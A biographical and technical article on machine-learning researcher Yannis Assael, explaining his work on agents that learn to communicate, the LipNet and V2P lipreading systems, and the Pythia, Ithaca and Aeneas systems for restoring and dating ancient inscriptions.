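# Yannis Assael: education, research and career at Google DeepMind

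## Studies in Greece and Britain, and first research on agents that learn to communicate (to 2016)

Yannis Assael (in full, Ioannis Alexandros Assael) is a Greek researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve by training on examples or by trial and error. He is a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory, and is best known for systems that read lips and systems that restore and date damaged ancient inscriptions. His doctoral research began with communication between artificial agents, which the Delphi Economic Forum's speaker biography, *Yannis Assael* (2026), also lists among his fields.

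### Education

Assael earned his first degree in 2013 from the Department of Applied Informatics at the University of Macedonia, in Thessaloniki, where his course combined economics and computer science. As a student he completed more than 50 freelance projects, from websites to mobile applications for television stations and universities, and joined a few small research projects. He suggests in an interview for the University of Oxford's *Meet our alumni* that this work may have helped him win his place at Oxford.

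That place was on the one-year MSc in Computer Science, with a full scholarship from Greece's State Scholarships Foundation, according to the University of Macedonia's *Giannis Assael*. In 2014 he received the Tony Hoare Prize for the best overall performance in his year. The class averages 43 students, according to University College Oxford's *Hoare Prize*.

During the MSc, Assael took his first machine-learning course with Nando de Freitas, a prominent researcher in the field who had just joined the department. Assael already knew that he liked research, and in the alumni interview he credits de Freitas's teaching with showing him which field he wanted to work in. He also names the course as the reason he later returned for a doctorate.

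He first took an MRes (a research master's degree) in machine learning at Imperial College London, on a full scholarship from HiPEDS, a doctoral training programme there, and finished second in his class. Around this time he was also first author of a 2015 preprint, with Wahlström, Schön and Deisenroth, on learning to control a physical system directly from camera pixels.

He then returned to Oxford for a DPhil (doctorate) as a member of Wolfson College. De Freitas and Shimon Whiteson supervised him, and an Oxford-Google DeepMind Graduate Scholarship funded the degree. Sources disagree slightly about the dates. The Delphi biography gives 2016 for his return, while Wikipedia's *Yannis Assael* dates the scholarship from 2015. He was certainly at Oxford by February 2016, when newspapers were covering a paper that listed his Oxford affiliation. Wikipedia gives 2019 as the end date, and his thesis,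 *Deep learning for communication*, is dated Trinity (summer) term 2019. Oxford's departmental page, *Yannis Assael*, gives his leaving date as 13 January 2020, and the university's archive received the thesis two days later. He most likely finished the text in 2019 and completed the formalities in January 2020.

Assael's thesis, *Deep Learning for Communication: Emergence, Recognition and Synthesis* (2019), borrows a model in which a sender turns a meaning into a message and the message into a signal, and a receiver reverses the steps. Each main chapter covers one part of that process. One is about agents that invent a way of communicating, another about lipreading (the work that led him to a start-up and to DeepMind), and the last about synthetic speech that adapts to a new speaker from a few minutes of recordings. All three chapters are based on joint papers, and Assael states what he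 contributed to each. His other publications from these years are more varied, and include a paper on how risk-averse firms evade tax and another comparing circuits in the brain's cortex with a type of neural network.

### Networks, gradients and rewards

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an answer. To train the network, a program measures how wrong the answer is and computes the gradient, which is how fast and in which direction the error would change if each weight were increased slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the error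 through every layer. Every operation along the way must have a slope, so backpropagation can't pass through a hard yes-or-no step.

Reinforcement learning suits problems where nobody can supply the right answer. An agent acts, its surroundings change, and now and then it receives a reward. In deep Q-learning, the method behind both of Assael's 2016 papers on communicating agents, a neural network estimates a quantity Q(s, u), the total future reward to expect from taking action u in state s. After each step, training moves that estimate towards

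r + γ max Q(s′, u′)

which is the reward r just received plus the best value the network predicts from the next state s′, scaled by a discount factor γ of at most 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q. With a small probability it picks at random instead, so that it keeps exploring.

This becomes harder with several agents, because each agent's teammates keep changing their behaviour as they learn. If each agent also sees only part of the situation, the team can benefit from communicating. Assael and Jakob Foerster, another doctoral student in the same laboratory, wanted to know whether agents could work out a code for communicating by themselves.

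### Hats and a light switch

Foerster, Assael and colleagues took their first test cases from two puzzles that companies such as Google and Goldman Sachs have used in job interviews. In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), they turned both into tasks for teams of agents.

In the hats riddle, an executioner lines up 100 prisoners and puts a red or blue hat on each. Every prisoner can see the hats in front of him, but not his own or those behind. Starting from the back, each prisoner must name the colour of his hat, and is killed if he is wrong. Everyone hears the answers, but nobody finds out which were correct. The prisoners can agree on a plan the night before.

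In the best plan, the man at the back says "blue" if he sees an even number of blue hats and "red" if he sees an odd number. He has a 50% chance of surviving. The next man counts the blue hats he can see. If the count has changed from even to odd or from odd to even, his own hat is blue. Otherwise it is red. Everyone further forward uses the same method, taking the earlier answers into account, so 99 of the 100 are certain to live.

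In the switch riddle, the prisoners are held in separate cells. Each day the warden picks one at random, possibly someone he has picked before, and takes him to a room with a light bulb and a switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and may flip the switch. He may also announce that every prisoner has now visited the room. If he is right, all go free, and if he is wrong, all die. With unlimited time, the prisoners can succeed by appointing a counter. Each of the others turns the light on only once, the counter alone turns it off, and when he has done so n − 1 times (for n prisoners) he makes the announcement. To keep the computation manageable, the experiments gave the agents only 4n − 6 days, which is six days for three prisoners and ten for four. The team received a reward of 1 for a true announcement, −1 for a false one, and 0 if no one made an announcement.

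The network that played these games was recurrent, meaning that it carries an internal state from one step to the next and so gives the agent a memory. Simply training one such network per agent worked poorly. Foerster and colleagues therefore made three changes and called the result DDRQN, for deep distributed recurrent Q-networks:

- All the agents use the same weights, and each receives its own number as an input, so that their behaviour can still differ.
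- Each agent receives its previous action as an input.
- Training no longer uses experience replay, the usual practice of learning again from stored episodes, because old episodes show teammates behaving in ways they have since abandoned.

They then removed the changes one at a time in the three-prisoner switch game. Without shared weights, the agents could hardly learn the task. Without the previous action as an input, they did little better than if they had always announced on the last day. With experience replay turned back on, the agents had still not reached the best possible score after 50,000 episodes.

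With all three changes, three agents solved the switch riddle perfectly. They began to communicate after about 3,500 episodes, when their learning curve separated from that of a control run with the switch disabled. With four agents, most runs approached 90% of the score available to a player who could see everything, but some did no better than the last-day rule.

In the hats experiments, Foerster and colleagues checked how often the agent at the back actually signalled odd or even. It did so every time in teams of three and five and 79.6% of the time in teams of eight. In teams of 12, 16 and 20 the figure was between 50% and 53%, about what guessing would produce, yet those teams scored close to the optimum. The researchers believe that the larger teams spread information about one another's hats over many answers, but they did not measure this.

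*New Scientist* and the *Independent* both covered the paper's work on the hat riddle, according to the University of Oxford's *AI solves a version of the 100 hat riddle*. The Independent's *Can you solve the '100 hat riddle'* (2016) appeared on 20 February. The experiments used a smaller version of the riddle, with teams of at most 20 members.

### RIAL and DIAL

The second paper, by Foerster, Assael and colleagues, appeared at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference held in Barcelona that December. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared two ways for agents to learn what to say.

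In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is one more kind of action. The network estimates a value for each possible move and, separately, for each possible message, and the agent chooses one of each. The sender learns only from the rewards that follow. If it tries a useful message before the receiver knows how to respond, no reward comes, and training steers the sender away from that message. The two agents therefore have to discover the message and the right response to it at the same time.

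Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the sender's and receiver's networks during training. The sender's message is an ordinary number that feeds directly into the receiver's network, so the gradient of the receiver's error can pass back through the message to the sender's weights. The sender's network is therefore trained on whether the number should have been larger or smaller, not only on whether the message worked.

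The game itself allows only a single bit, on or off. A component called the discretise/regularise unit (DRU) bridges the gap, with one formula for training and another for use:

In training: DRU(m) = Logistic(N(m, σ))

In use: DRU(m) = 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0

Here N(m, σ) is a random draw from a bell curve centred on m with standard deviation σ, so training adds noise to every message. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The rule used after training is a step function with no slope to pass back, so training needs the smooth version.

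Without the noise, a number with many decimal places could carry far more than one bit, and the agents would come to depend on detail that is lost when the message becomes binary. In most experiments σ was 2. A message of m = 0.5 will then often reach the receiver as anything from about 0.18 to 0.92, too wide a range to be useful. A message of m = 8 arrives at 0.98 or above even when the noise lowers it by two standard deviations. Training therefore pushes messages towards the two extremes, and converting them to binary afterwards, with zero as the cutoff, loses little. Foerster and colleagues observed this in the switch game, where messages bunched around the middle without noise and split into two groups with it. They loosely connect the finding to the old question of why human language uses discrete units.

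### What three prisoners worked out

To see what code DIAL had found for the three-prisoner switch riddle, the researchers sampled 1,000 episodes and extracted a decision tree from them. In words, it comes to this:

- On day 1, the visitor turns the light on.
- On day 2, a visitor who was also there on day 1 turns it off. A new visitor leaves it on.
- From day 3, anyone who has been before leaves the switch alone. A new visitor who finds the light off turns it on, and a new visitor who finds it on makes the announcement.

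From the end of day 2, "off" means that one prisoner has visited and "on" means that two have. No signal for three is needed, because the third prisoner to arrive ends the game. In the sequence A, A, B, A, C, prisoner A turns the light on during day 1 and off during day 2. On day 3, B arrives for the first time, finds the light off, knows he is the second visitor and turns it on. A returns and does nothing. C then arrives, sees the light on and correctly announces that all three have visited. The scheme never produces a false announcement, but it requires each agent to keep track of the day and whether it has been in the room before. The recurrent network's memory allows it to do this.

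With four prisoners, one bit is no longer enough to record how many have already visited, which could be one, two or three. The earlier DDRQN agents typically used the bit to distinguish two earlier visitors from three, and made a false announcement about 5% of the time. The number of possible strategies also grows sharply. At each step an agent is outside the room, inside with the light on, or inside with the light off, so there are 88,572 possible histories over ten days. For each history the agent has four options (announce or not, light on or off), so one agent has 4^88,572 possible policies and a team of four has 4^354,288.

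Foerster and colleagues compared RIAL and DIAL, each with shared and with separate weights, against a baseline team that shared weights but could not communicate. With three prisoners, all four combinations reached the best possible score within 5,000 episodes, well above the baseline. DIAL with shared weights got there much faster than RIAL, and sharing weights sped up both methods. In the harder task with four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights performed best. DIAL with separate weights did about as well as RIAL, and RIAL with separate weights did not beat the baseline.

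Two further games used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In one, two agents each see a digit, send one bit per step, and have to guess the other's digit after five steps. The last bit arrives too late to use, but the other four allow 16 codes, enough for the ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits and reached optimal performance, while RIAL failed to learn. In the other game, the digits are coloured, and the single bit available can convey either the colour or whether the digit is odd or even. The second option earns a higher reward. DIAL again did clearly better, while RIAL stayed close to poor solutions.

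Assael explains in the thesis why trial and error does so badly in the coloured game. Until the receiver has learned to use the bit, the reward is as likely to be +1 as −1 whatever the sender transmits, so RIAL's learning signal for the sender averages out to zero. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the positive and negative cases do not cancel. Assael also reports a limit of DIAL. When agents had one bit to describe ten digits and the noise was low (σ = 0.5), their score fell to about 0.7 of its training level once messages became binary, because they had been encoding extra information in the decimals.

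### Credit and reception

Both papers list Foerster, Assael, de Freitas and Whiteson in that order, and state that Foerster and Assael contributed equally. Assael says his share of the RIAL and DIAL work was research on the network architecture, the stability of the algorithms, and the experimental software, which the team later released publicly.

Foerster and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, deep reinforcement learning had not produced a communication protocol before the riddle paper. But Kasai and colleagues had trained agents to learn the content of messages in 2008, though with lookup tables instead of neural networks. In 2016 Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus also trained communicating agents by backpropagation, using continuous messages. DIAL differs from their work in that it trains with continuous messages and then runs on discrete ones.

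The NIPS reviews of *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) were mixed. One referee called it a strong paper with impressive results, but wondered whether the authors had found a general principle or had engineered one difficult system to work. Another considered the work a fairly straightforward application of existing recurrent Q-learning and asked for something beyond toy tasks. In the most pointed objection, a referee noted that DIAL no longer found the optimal policy when the number of prisoners rose from three to four, even with roughly ten times as much training, and that teams of four are still very small. The same referee doubted that the method revealed much about human teams, whose members do not share memories. The authors' reply persuaded this referee to raise the rating slightly. In print, Foerster and colleagues described the result modestly,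 as "a first attempt" at learning communication and language with deep learning.

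## Lipreading, a start-up and the move to DeepMind (2016 to 2019)

In the second year of his doctorate, Assael turned from codes that agents invent to human speech. Speech recognition was improving quickly but still worked poorly with background noise, whereas people in a noisy room can understand more by watching the speaker's mouth. Assael says in his interview for the University of Oxford that this contrast inspired the lipreading work. His main partner was Brendan Shillingford, another doctoral student in the department, who later worked with him on inscriptions. Assael's supervisors, de Freitas and Whiteson, were the other two authors.

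Lipreading is hard because much of speech happens out of sight. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost the same because p, b and m all begin with closed lips and differ in the throat and nose, so a lipreader has to use context to tell them apart. Most earlier deep-learning systems classified one word at a time and so couldn't use that context. In *LipNet* (2016), Assael, Shillingford and colleagues presented a network that turns a video of a mouth into a whole sentence. They call it the first sentence-level lipreader trained end to end, meaning that training adjusts every stage together, from pixels to text. Goldschen and colleagues had lipread sentences in 1997, but with older statistical methods and speech sounds marked out by hand.

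### From video frames to letters

LipNet's input is a three-second clip of 75 frames. In each frame, face-tracking software marks 68 points on the speaker's face and uses them to crop the image to a 100-by-50-pixel rectangle around the mouth.

The network begins with three convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small block of weights across its input, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. In LipNet's first layer, the block covers 5 by 5 pixels in three consecutive frames, rather than a patch of one picture as in an ordinary image network, so it can respond to movement, such as lips parting, as well as to shape. The layer has 32 of these blocks, each with its own weights. By the end of the third layer, the network has reduced each frame to 1,728 numbers.

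Next, two recurrent layers each process the clip both forwards and backwards, so the output for any frame can depend on everything before and after it. A final layer then gives each frame a probability for each of 27 characters and a "blank" that stands for no new character.

### Summing over alignments

Training such a network poses a problem, because the transcript gives the sentence but not which frames belong to which letter. Assael and Shillingford used a standard solution from speech recognition, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006. CTC converts a string of one symbol per frame into text by merging adjacent repeats and then deleting the blanks. Many strings therefore produce the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

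p(text | video) = Σ p(u₁ | video) × p(u₂ | video) × … × p(u_T | video)

Here T is the number of frames, u₁ to u_T are the symbols in one string, and the sum covers every string that reduces to the text.

Suppose a clip has only three frames and the right answer is "am". In the first frame the network gives a, m and blank the probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. In the second it gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and in the third 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With the blank written as a dash, five strings reduce to "am":

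| String | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| aam | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.147 |
| amm | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.196 |
| –am | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.042 |
| a–m | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.147 |
| am– | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.056 |
| Total | | 0.588 |

Each of the five strings has a probability below 0.2, but together they give "am" a probability of nearly 0.59. Training adjusts the weights to raise this total, regardless of which strings gain. The blank also makes double letters possible. To spell "bee", the network must put a blank between the two e's, or they merge into one.

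A 75-frame clip has far too many strings to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently by reusing partial results. After training, the system searches for the most probable sentence, using a small language model to score how plausible each run of letters is.

### The GRID test

The researchers trained and tested LipNet on GRID, a public collection in which 34 speakers each say 1,000 six-word sentences. Every sentence consists of a command, colour, preposition, letter, digit and adverb, in that order, as in "set blue by A four please". There are 25 possible letters, ten digits and four choices for each of the other words, which makes 64,000 possible sentences. Random guessing would get about 19% of the words right.

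The main measure was the word error rate (WER). It counts the smallest number of word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) needed to turn the system's output into the correct sentence, and divides by the number of words in that sentence (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the output for the example above were "set blue at A four", it would have one wrong word and one missing word out of six, a WER of 33%. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters in place of words.

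Assael and colleagues ran two versions of the test. One held back 255 sentences from each speaker, so LipNet had already seen the same people saying other sentences. The other held back four speakers entirely. For comparison, three hearing-impaired members of the Oxford Students' Disability Community who could lipread learned the sentence pattern, watched ten minutes of captioned examples and transcribed 300 clips. The researchers also tested two simplified versions of LipNet and their own copy of an earlier recurrent network. The word error rates were:

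| Lipreader | Unseen speakers | Known speakers |
|---|---|---|
| LipNet | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| LipNet without the language model | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| LipNet with convolutions over space only | 26.7% | 11.6% |
| Earlier recurrent network | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| Three human lipreaders, average | 47.7% | not tested |

LipNet's character error rate was 6.4% for unseen speakers and 1.9% for speakers seen in training. Convolving over time as well as space more than halved the errors, while the language model made a much smaller difference. Most of the remaining mistakes were confusions between sounds that look alike on the lips.

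The paper's headline figure of 95.2% accuracy comes from the test with known speakers. The fair comparison with the human lipreaders uses error rates for unseen speakers, which were 11.4% for the network and 47.7% for the humans. But only three people were tested, with individual error rates from 35.5% to 57.3%, and they had far less practice with GRID than the network, which was trained on 28,775 clips.

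Shillingford acknowledged to Gillespie, in *Could this Oxford-developed software help solve the tricky problem of lip-reading?*, that GRID's fixed grammar and limited vocabulary were "why LipNet performs so well there", but he saw no sign that it would do badly with more varied training data. According to the University of Oxford's *LipNet AI takes lip reading into the future*, LipNet had worked only with short, formulaic videos of well-lit people facing the camera, and was unsuitable for surveillance. Assael told Gillespie that the aim was to help people who are hard of hearing, and listed silent dictation, better hearing aids and the processing of silent films among the possible uses.

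In his thesis, Assael says he worked on LipNet's data processing and network design, ran the experiments and the comparison with humans, and worked with linguists to analyse which parts of the video the network relied on.

### A company and a new employer

The invention attracted investors, and the researchers formed a start-up, also called LipNet. The University of Macedonia lists Assael as a co-founder of LipNet.ai in 2017. Assael told the University of Oxford that the research team "soon" joined Google DeepMind. Neither source gives a date for the move or makes clear whether DeepMind bought the company or only hired its people.

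The team already had ties to DeepMind, which employed de Freitas and helped to fund Assael's scholarship. By 2018 Assael and Shillingford were publishing with DeepMind and Google affiliations. Assael's new job overlapped with the last part of his DPhil at Oxford.

DeepMind was also involved in a separate lipreading project with Joon Son Chung of Oxford's engineering department. Chung's group trained its system, Watch, Attend and Spell, on thousands of hours of BBC News programmes. According to BBC News' *Towards a lip-reading computer*, the system got about 50% of words right, while professional lipreaders given the same clips got 12%. Two of Chung's colleagues on the project helped with Assael's next system, Andrew Senior as a co-author and Andrew Zisserman as an adviser.

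### From GRID to YouTube

The next system was Vision to Phoneme, or V2P. *Large-Scale Visual Speech Recognition* (Shillingford, Assael and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which was intended to lipread ordinary English with an open vocabulary. Shillingford and Assael were again equal first authors, this time on a team of about 15, and the paper appeared at the Interspeech conference in 2019.

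GRID has 28 hours of video and 51 different words, so the team needed much more data. They began with 140,000 hours of transcribed speech from YouTube and filtered out blurred clips, small faces, cuts between shots, and faces turned more than 30 degrees from the camera. Another neural network checked that the lips matched the soundtrack, to catch voice-overs. About 2% of the clips passed. The resulting dataset had 3,886 hours of video, about eight times as many as the largest earlier collection, and a vocabulary of 127,055 words. Assael says he wrote the parallel processing pipeline, introduced new smoothing and filtering steps, and worked on the design of the network and how to scale it up.

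V2P kept LipNet's general design of convolutions over space and time, recurrent layers and CTC, but had about seven times as many weights (49 million instead of 7 million). The main change was that V2P predicts phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and a separate program handles spelling.

Shillingford and colleagues use the words "fare" and "fair" to explain why they predict phonemes instead of letters. CTC treats the symbol at each step as independent of the others. If both spellings are equally likely, a network that predicts letters will give r and i equal probability as the third letter, and e and r equal probability as the fourth. It then gives a probability of one quarter each to "fare", "fair", "farr" and "faie", although the last two aren't words. Predicting phonemes avoids this problem because both words have the same sequence of sounds.

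A decoder then turns the phonemes into words. It merges repeats and removes blanks, looks up which words the phonemes could form, and uses a language model to score how well each word fits the four before it. Because the dictionary and language model are separate from the network, engineers can add words or switch to a specialised vocabulary without retraining it.

The team tested V2P on 37 minutes of YouTube video that it had not seen in training. They also hired professional lipreaders, who saw the speaker's whole head and could play each clip up to ten times, at normal or half speed. In one condition the professionals had no other information. In the other they knew the video's title and category and the first six words of the clip. The word error rates were:

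| Lipreader | WER |
|---|---|
| Professionals without context | 92.9% |
| Professionals with context | 86.4% |
| LipNet design, predicting characters | 93.0% |
| LipNet design, predicting phonemes | 89.8% |
| Variant of Watch, Attend and Spell | 76.8% |
| V2P with word frequencies in place of the language model | 53.6% |
| V2P | 40.9% |
| Speech recogniser using the sound alone | 18.3% |

V2P also did slightly better than the best previous system on LRS3-TED, a collection of recorded talks, with a WER of 55.1% against 57.9%. It had not been trained on those talks, and many of them show faces at angles outside its range. On the clips that met its own filtering rules, its WER was 47.0%.

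### Limits and medical purpose

V2P works only with good-quality video of someone facing the camera at a suitable distance. Shillingford and colleagues describe its main purpose as medical. Some patients can move their lips but can't produce a voice, for example after throat surgery or a tracheostomy, an operation that opens an airway in the neck. American hospitals performed 103,925 tracheostomies in 2014. Some are emergencies, and patients can wake up unable to speak, having had no warning or time to learn another way to communicate. Those with spinal injuries may also be unable to write. Shillingford and colleagues suggest that lipreading software could help such patients in hospital and later let them use the telephone. This remained a hypothesis, because all the tests used videos of people speaking aloud.

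### The claim to have solved the problem

In the alumni interview with the University of Oxford, Assael says that the research "solved Audio-Visual Speech Recognition for the first time", surpassing professionals, and that the start-up followed. That order of events suggests he means LipNet. The claim is too strong, because LipNet used no sound and its paper mentions combining video with audio only as future work. Assael later co-authored a 2019 paper on audio-visual recognition, led by Takaki Makino.

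V2P's results also show how far LipNet was from solving lipreading in general. When the team retrained LipNet's design on YouTube video, even the better version had a word error rate of 89.8%. That was roughly level with the professional lipreaders, whereas the people LipNet clearly beat on GRID were three student volunteers. LipNet's small size explains part of the failure, since a much larger related model reduced the error rate to 72.7%. V2P beat the professionals by a wide margin, but it still made about two errors for every five words, more than twice as many as the recogniser that used sound. In his thesis, Assael makes the narrower claim that LipNet was the first model to solve sentence-level lipreading end to end, which is reasonable for GRID's restricted sentences.

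### Lipreading since V2P

Since 2018, the best systems' error rates on LRS3, the collection of talks on which V2P scored 55.1%, have fallen below 17%, according to Jain and Harte (2026) in *The Lipreading Gap*. Large training sets still matter. *Head-Pose-Aware Visual Speech Recognition with FiLM Modulation* (2026), which tackles turned heads, attributes much of the remaining gap between its results and a leading system's to that system's far larger training set.

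Jain and Harte also tested three current types of model on 2,189 single words, without sentence context. The best model had a WER of 65%, against 83% for human participants. The models' errors depended more on how rare a word was in the training data than on how hard it was for people to lipread. A program given only the first three sounds of each word, and no video, identified 41% of the words, compared with 17% for the human lipreaders. Jain and Harte conclude that the models rely mainly on patterns of language and much less on the video. The program had some advantage over the lipreaders, though, because it received three correct sounds that they had to work out from the speaker's mouth.

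## Restoring, placing and dating ancient inscriptions (2019 to 2026)

Assael's work on ancient inscriptions began in 2017 in conversation with Thea Sommerschield. Both were doctoral students, she in ancient history at Oxford. Sommerschield was studying Greek inscriptions from Sicily and explained to him why they were so hard to read, Marchant reports in *How AI is unlocking ancient texts*. Assael thought machine learning could help. They took the idea to her supervisor, Jonathan Prag, according to Merton College's *Uncovering Ancient History with AI*. She and Assael have led the work together ever since, including during her fellowships in Venice and Nottingham, which Durham University's *Thea Sommerschield* lists.

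Epigraphy is the study of texts written on durable materials such as stone, metal and pottery. Few of these texts survive whole. To fill a gap, an epigrapher looks for other inscriptions with similar wording, function or setting, called parallels. Epigraphers recall some parallels from memory and find others by searching digital collections, but a search for an exact string of letters misses useful texts with slightly different wording.

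Placing and dating a text can be just as hard. People have moved or trafficked many inscriptions far from their original locations, and radiocarbon dating doesn't work on stone or metal. Historians rely instead on dialect, letter shapes and content, and often settle for a wide range of dates. Sommerschield, quoted in Language Log's *AI for reconstructing degraded Latin text*, compares the task to a giant jigsaw puzzle with about 90% of the pieces missing.

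### Pythia

The first system, Pythia, only filled gaps in inscriptions. Assael, Sommerschield and Prag presented it in *Restoring ancient text using deep learning* (2019) and named it after the priestess who delivered Apollo's oracles at Delphi. They trained it on Greek inscriptions from the seventh century BC to the fifth century AD, from the online collection of the Packard Humanities Institute (PHI). Much of the work was cleaning the collection, because editors had recorded their notes and symbols inconsistently. The cleaned version, PHI-ML, has about 3.2 million words, with a hyphen for each letter that editors think is missing.

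Because nobody knows for certain what the lost passages said, the researchers hid between one and ten surviving characters and trained the network to recover them.

Pythia has two recurrent parts. One reads the damaged text in both directions, and the other writes the missing letters one at a time. For each position, the first part receives the letter and the word it belongs to, or the letter and an "unknown" marker if that word is damaged or rare. The second part uses attention, a mechanism that gives each position in the input a weight determining how much the part draws on it.

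The researchers tested this on an inscription containing the name Apollodorou. They put the same name in a second place, hid the first nine letters of that copy, and found that Pythia attended to the visible copy and filled the gap correctly. When they changed the visible name to Artemidorou, Pythia's restoration changed to match.

On test inscriptions, Pythia's character error rate was 30.1%, against 57.3% for human epigraphists. The humans were two doctoral students, who could search the training texts for parallels and managed about 50 restorations in two hours. Pythia also offers a ranked list of 20 suggestions, and the right answer was on the list 73.5% of the time. This is its top-20 accuracy. (Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the k highest-ranked guesses.)

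Most of the improvement came from reading in both directions. A version that read only forwards, without the extra word input, had an error rate of 42.2%. Reading in both directions cut this to 32.5%, and adding the word input cut it to 30.1%.

### Ithaca

The next system, Ithaca, restores a text and also estimates where and when it was written. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues described it in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, published in *Nature* in March 2022. The paper's nine authors also included Prag, Shillingford, researchers from the Athens University of Economics and Business, and de Freitas, Assael's former supervisor.

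For training, the team went back to PHI's 178,551 inscriptions and wrote more elaborate rules for cleaning them. Dates were particularly difficult because editors had entered them in several languages and with phrases such as "late 7th/6th ac." The resulting dataset, I.PHI, has 78,608 inscriptions with usable texts, regions and dates.

Ithaca's input has three parts for each character: a list of numbers for the letter, one for the word around it and one for its position. These lists are called embeddings, and training adjusts their values. They pass into a transformer, a type of network built around attention. Unlike a recurrent network, it lets distant positions in a text influence one another directly. Ithaca stacks eight transformer blocks and then sends the results to three small networks, or task heads:

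- The restoration head predicts the missing characters.
- The region head chooses among 84 regions of the ancient world.
- The date head divides its probability among the 160 decades from 800 BC to AD 800.

Dividing dates into decades let the researchers train Ithaca on inscriptions with uncertain dates. If historians place an inscription between 300 and 250 BC, each of the five decades in that range has a target probability of 20%. If an inscription is from 305 BC, the decade containing that year has a target probability of 100%. Training moves Ithaca's predicted distribution towards the target, so the researchers don't have to use the middle of a range as the true date.

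During training, the team also hid up to half the characters in a text and sometimes deleted words, to imitate the many ways stones are damaged. These steps gave the network more varied examples, which mattered because I.PHI is tiny compared with modern language datasets.

The restoration results were:

| Method | Character error rate | Top-1 accuracy | Top-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 59.6% | 25.3% | not measured |
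| Pythia, rebuilt for the comparison | 47.0% | 32.6% | 53.9% |
| Ithaca alone | 26.3% | 61.8% | 78.3% |
| Historians with Ithaca's suggestions | 18.3% | 71.7% | not measured |

Pythia's error rate here is much higher than its original 30.1%, but the test was different. I.PHI includes texts of 50 to 100 characters, which PHI-ML left out and which offer less context. The team also removed 9,441 duplicates, making it less likely that a model had already seen a test text during training. In 2019 they scored the model by averaging over all the test gaps. For Ithaca they calculated a separate average for each gap length from one to ten and then averaged the ten results, so long gaps counted as much as short ones. Assael and colleagues don't measure how much each change contributed.

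The jump from 25.3% to 71.7% became Ithaca's best-known result, but it comes from only two people. Both were graduate students with seven years of training, more capable than an average ancient historian but not yet established specialists. The researchers say the experiment was not a direct contest between historians and machines, partly because Ithaca can't take the historical and material context into account. The students did better with Ithaca's list of 20 suggestions than Ithaca did alone, which suggests they could often recognise the right answer when it wasn't ranked first.

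Ithaca identified the correct region for 70.8% of inscriptions and included it in its top three for 82.1%. Its dates were off by 29.3 years on average, with a median error of three years. Five annotators who used only the known distribution of Greek personal names identified the correct region 21.2% of the time, and their dates were off by 144.4 years on average.

The date error is the distance from Ithaca's average prediction to the nearest edge of the historians' range, or zero if the prediction falls inside it. For example, Ithaca's average for an inscription from Delos was 273 BC and the accepted range was 300 to 250 BC, so the error was zero. A wide range is easier to predict correctly, and a low error doesn't mean that Ithaca found the exact year.

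Ithaca also produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a text that most influenced a prediction. Ithaca dated an Athenian inscription about the expedition to Sicily to 413 BC, within the accepted range of 414 to 413 BC. The map highlighted the name Nikias, one of the expedition's commanders, and the Greek word for "generals". Historians can use these maps to judge whether a prediction rests on sensible evidence.

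### The disputed decrees

Assael and colleagues then applied Ithaca to an ongoing dispute over the dates of decrees from classical Athens. The traditional rule was that a four-bar sigma replaced the three-bar form in 446/5 BC, so no Athenian public document with a three-bar sigma could be later. The rule put several important decrees before that date, which affects how historians understand the growth of the Athenian empire. A few historians disagreed with it. In 1990, photographic enhancement and laser scanning supported moving one three-bar decree from 458 to 418 BC, and scholars then proposed later dates for others.

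The researchers removed the disputed decrees from the dataset, trained Ithaca on the rest and then used it to date them. Its average prediction was 421 BC. Ithaca's dates were on average five years away from the newly proposed ones, compared with 27 years for the traditional dates in I.PHI. The decree of Kleinias, which regulates the collection of tribute, has a traditional date of 448/7 BC and a revised date of 425/4, and Ithaca dated it to 424.

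This supports the later dates, but it isn't fully independent evidence. Ithaca works from transcribed text, which doesn't record the shape of a sigma, but it was trained on thousands of dates that historians had assigned, some of which may rest on the same kinds of judgement. Restoration raises a similar problem because I.PHI includes scholars' suggestions for missing passages. Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca only offers hypotheses for scholars to assess, and that its reasoning is no more circular than a historian's.

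Ithaca is free to use online and was receiving hundreds of queries a week by January 2025, according to Marchant. Researchers have used it to study tablets with questions for the oracle at Dodona, in north-western Greece. But according to Merton College, some academics distrust the technology and have resisted it, and academic culture, including a reluctance to share data, became one of the project's biggest challenges.

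### Aeneas

The team next turned to Latin inscriptions, whose many abbreviations posed a new difficulty. *Nature* published a paper on the resulting system, Aeneas, on 23 July 2025. Assael and Sommerschield again led the research, this time with colleagues at Google DeepMind, the universities of Nottingham, Warwick and Oxford, and the Athens University of Economics and Business.

Aeneas restores, places and dates texts as Ithaca does, but its main new feature is a search for parallels. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), the system turns each inscription into an embedding, here a list of numbers for the whole text. The embedding reflects the inscription's wording, its likely date and place, and its relation to other inscriptions. Texts with similar embeddings are likely to be related even if they share no exact phrase. When a historian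 enters a text, Aeneas finds those with the closest embeddings and ranks them by relevance.

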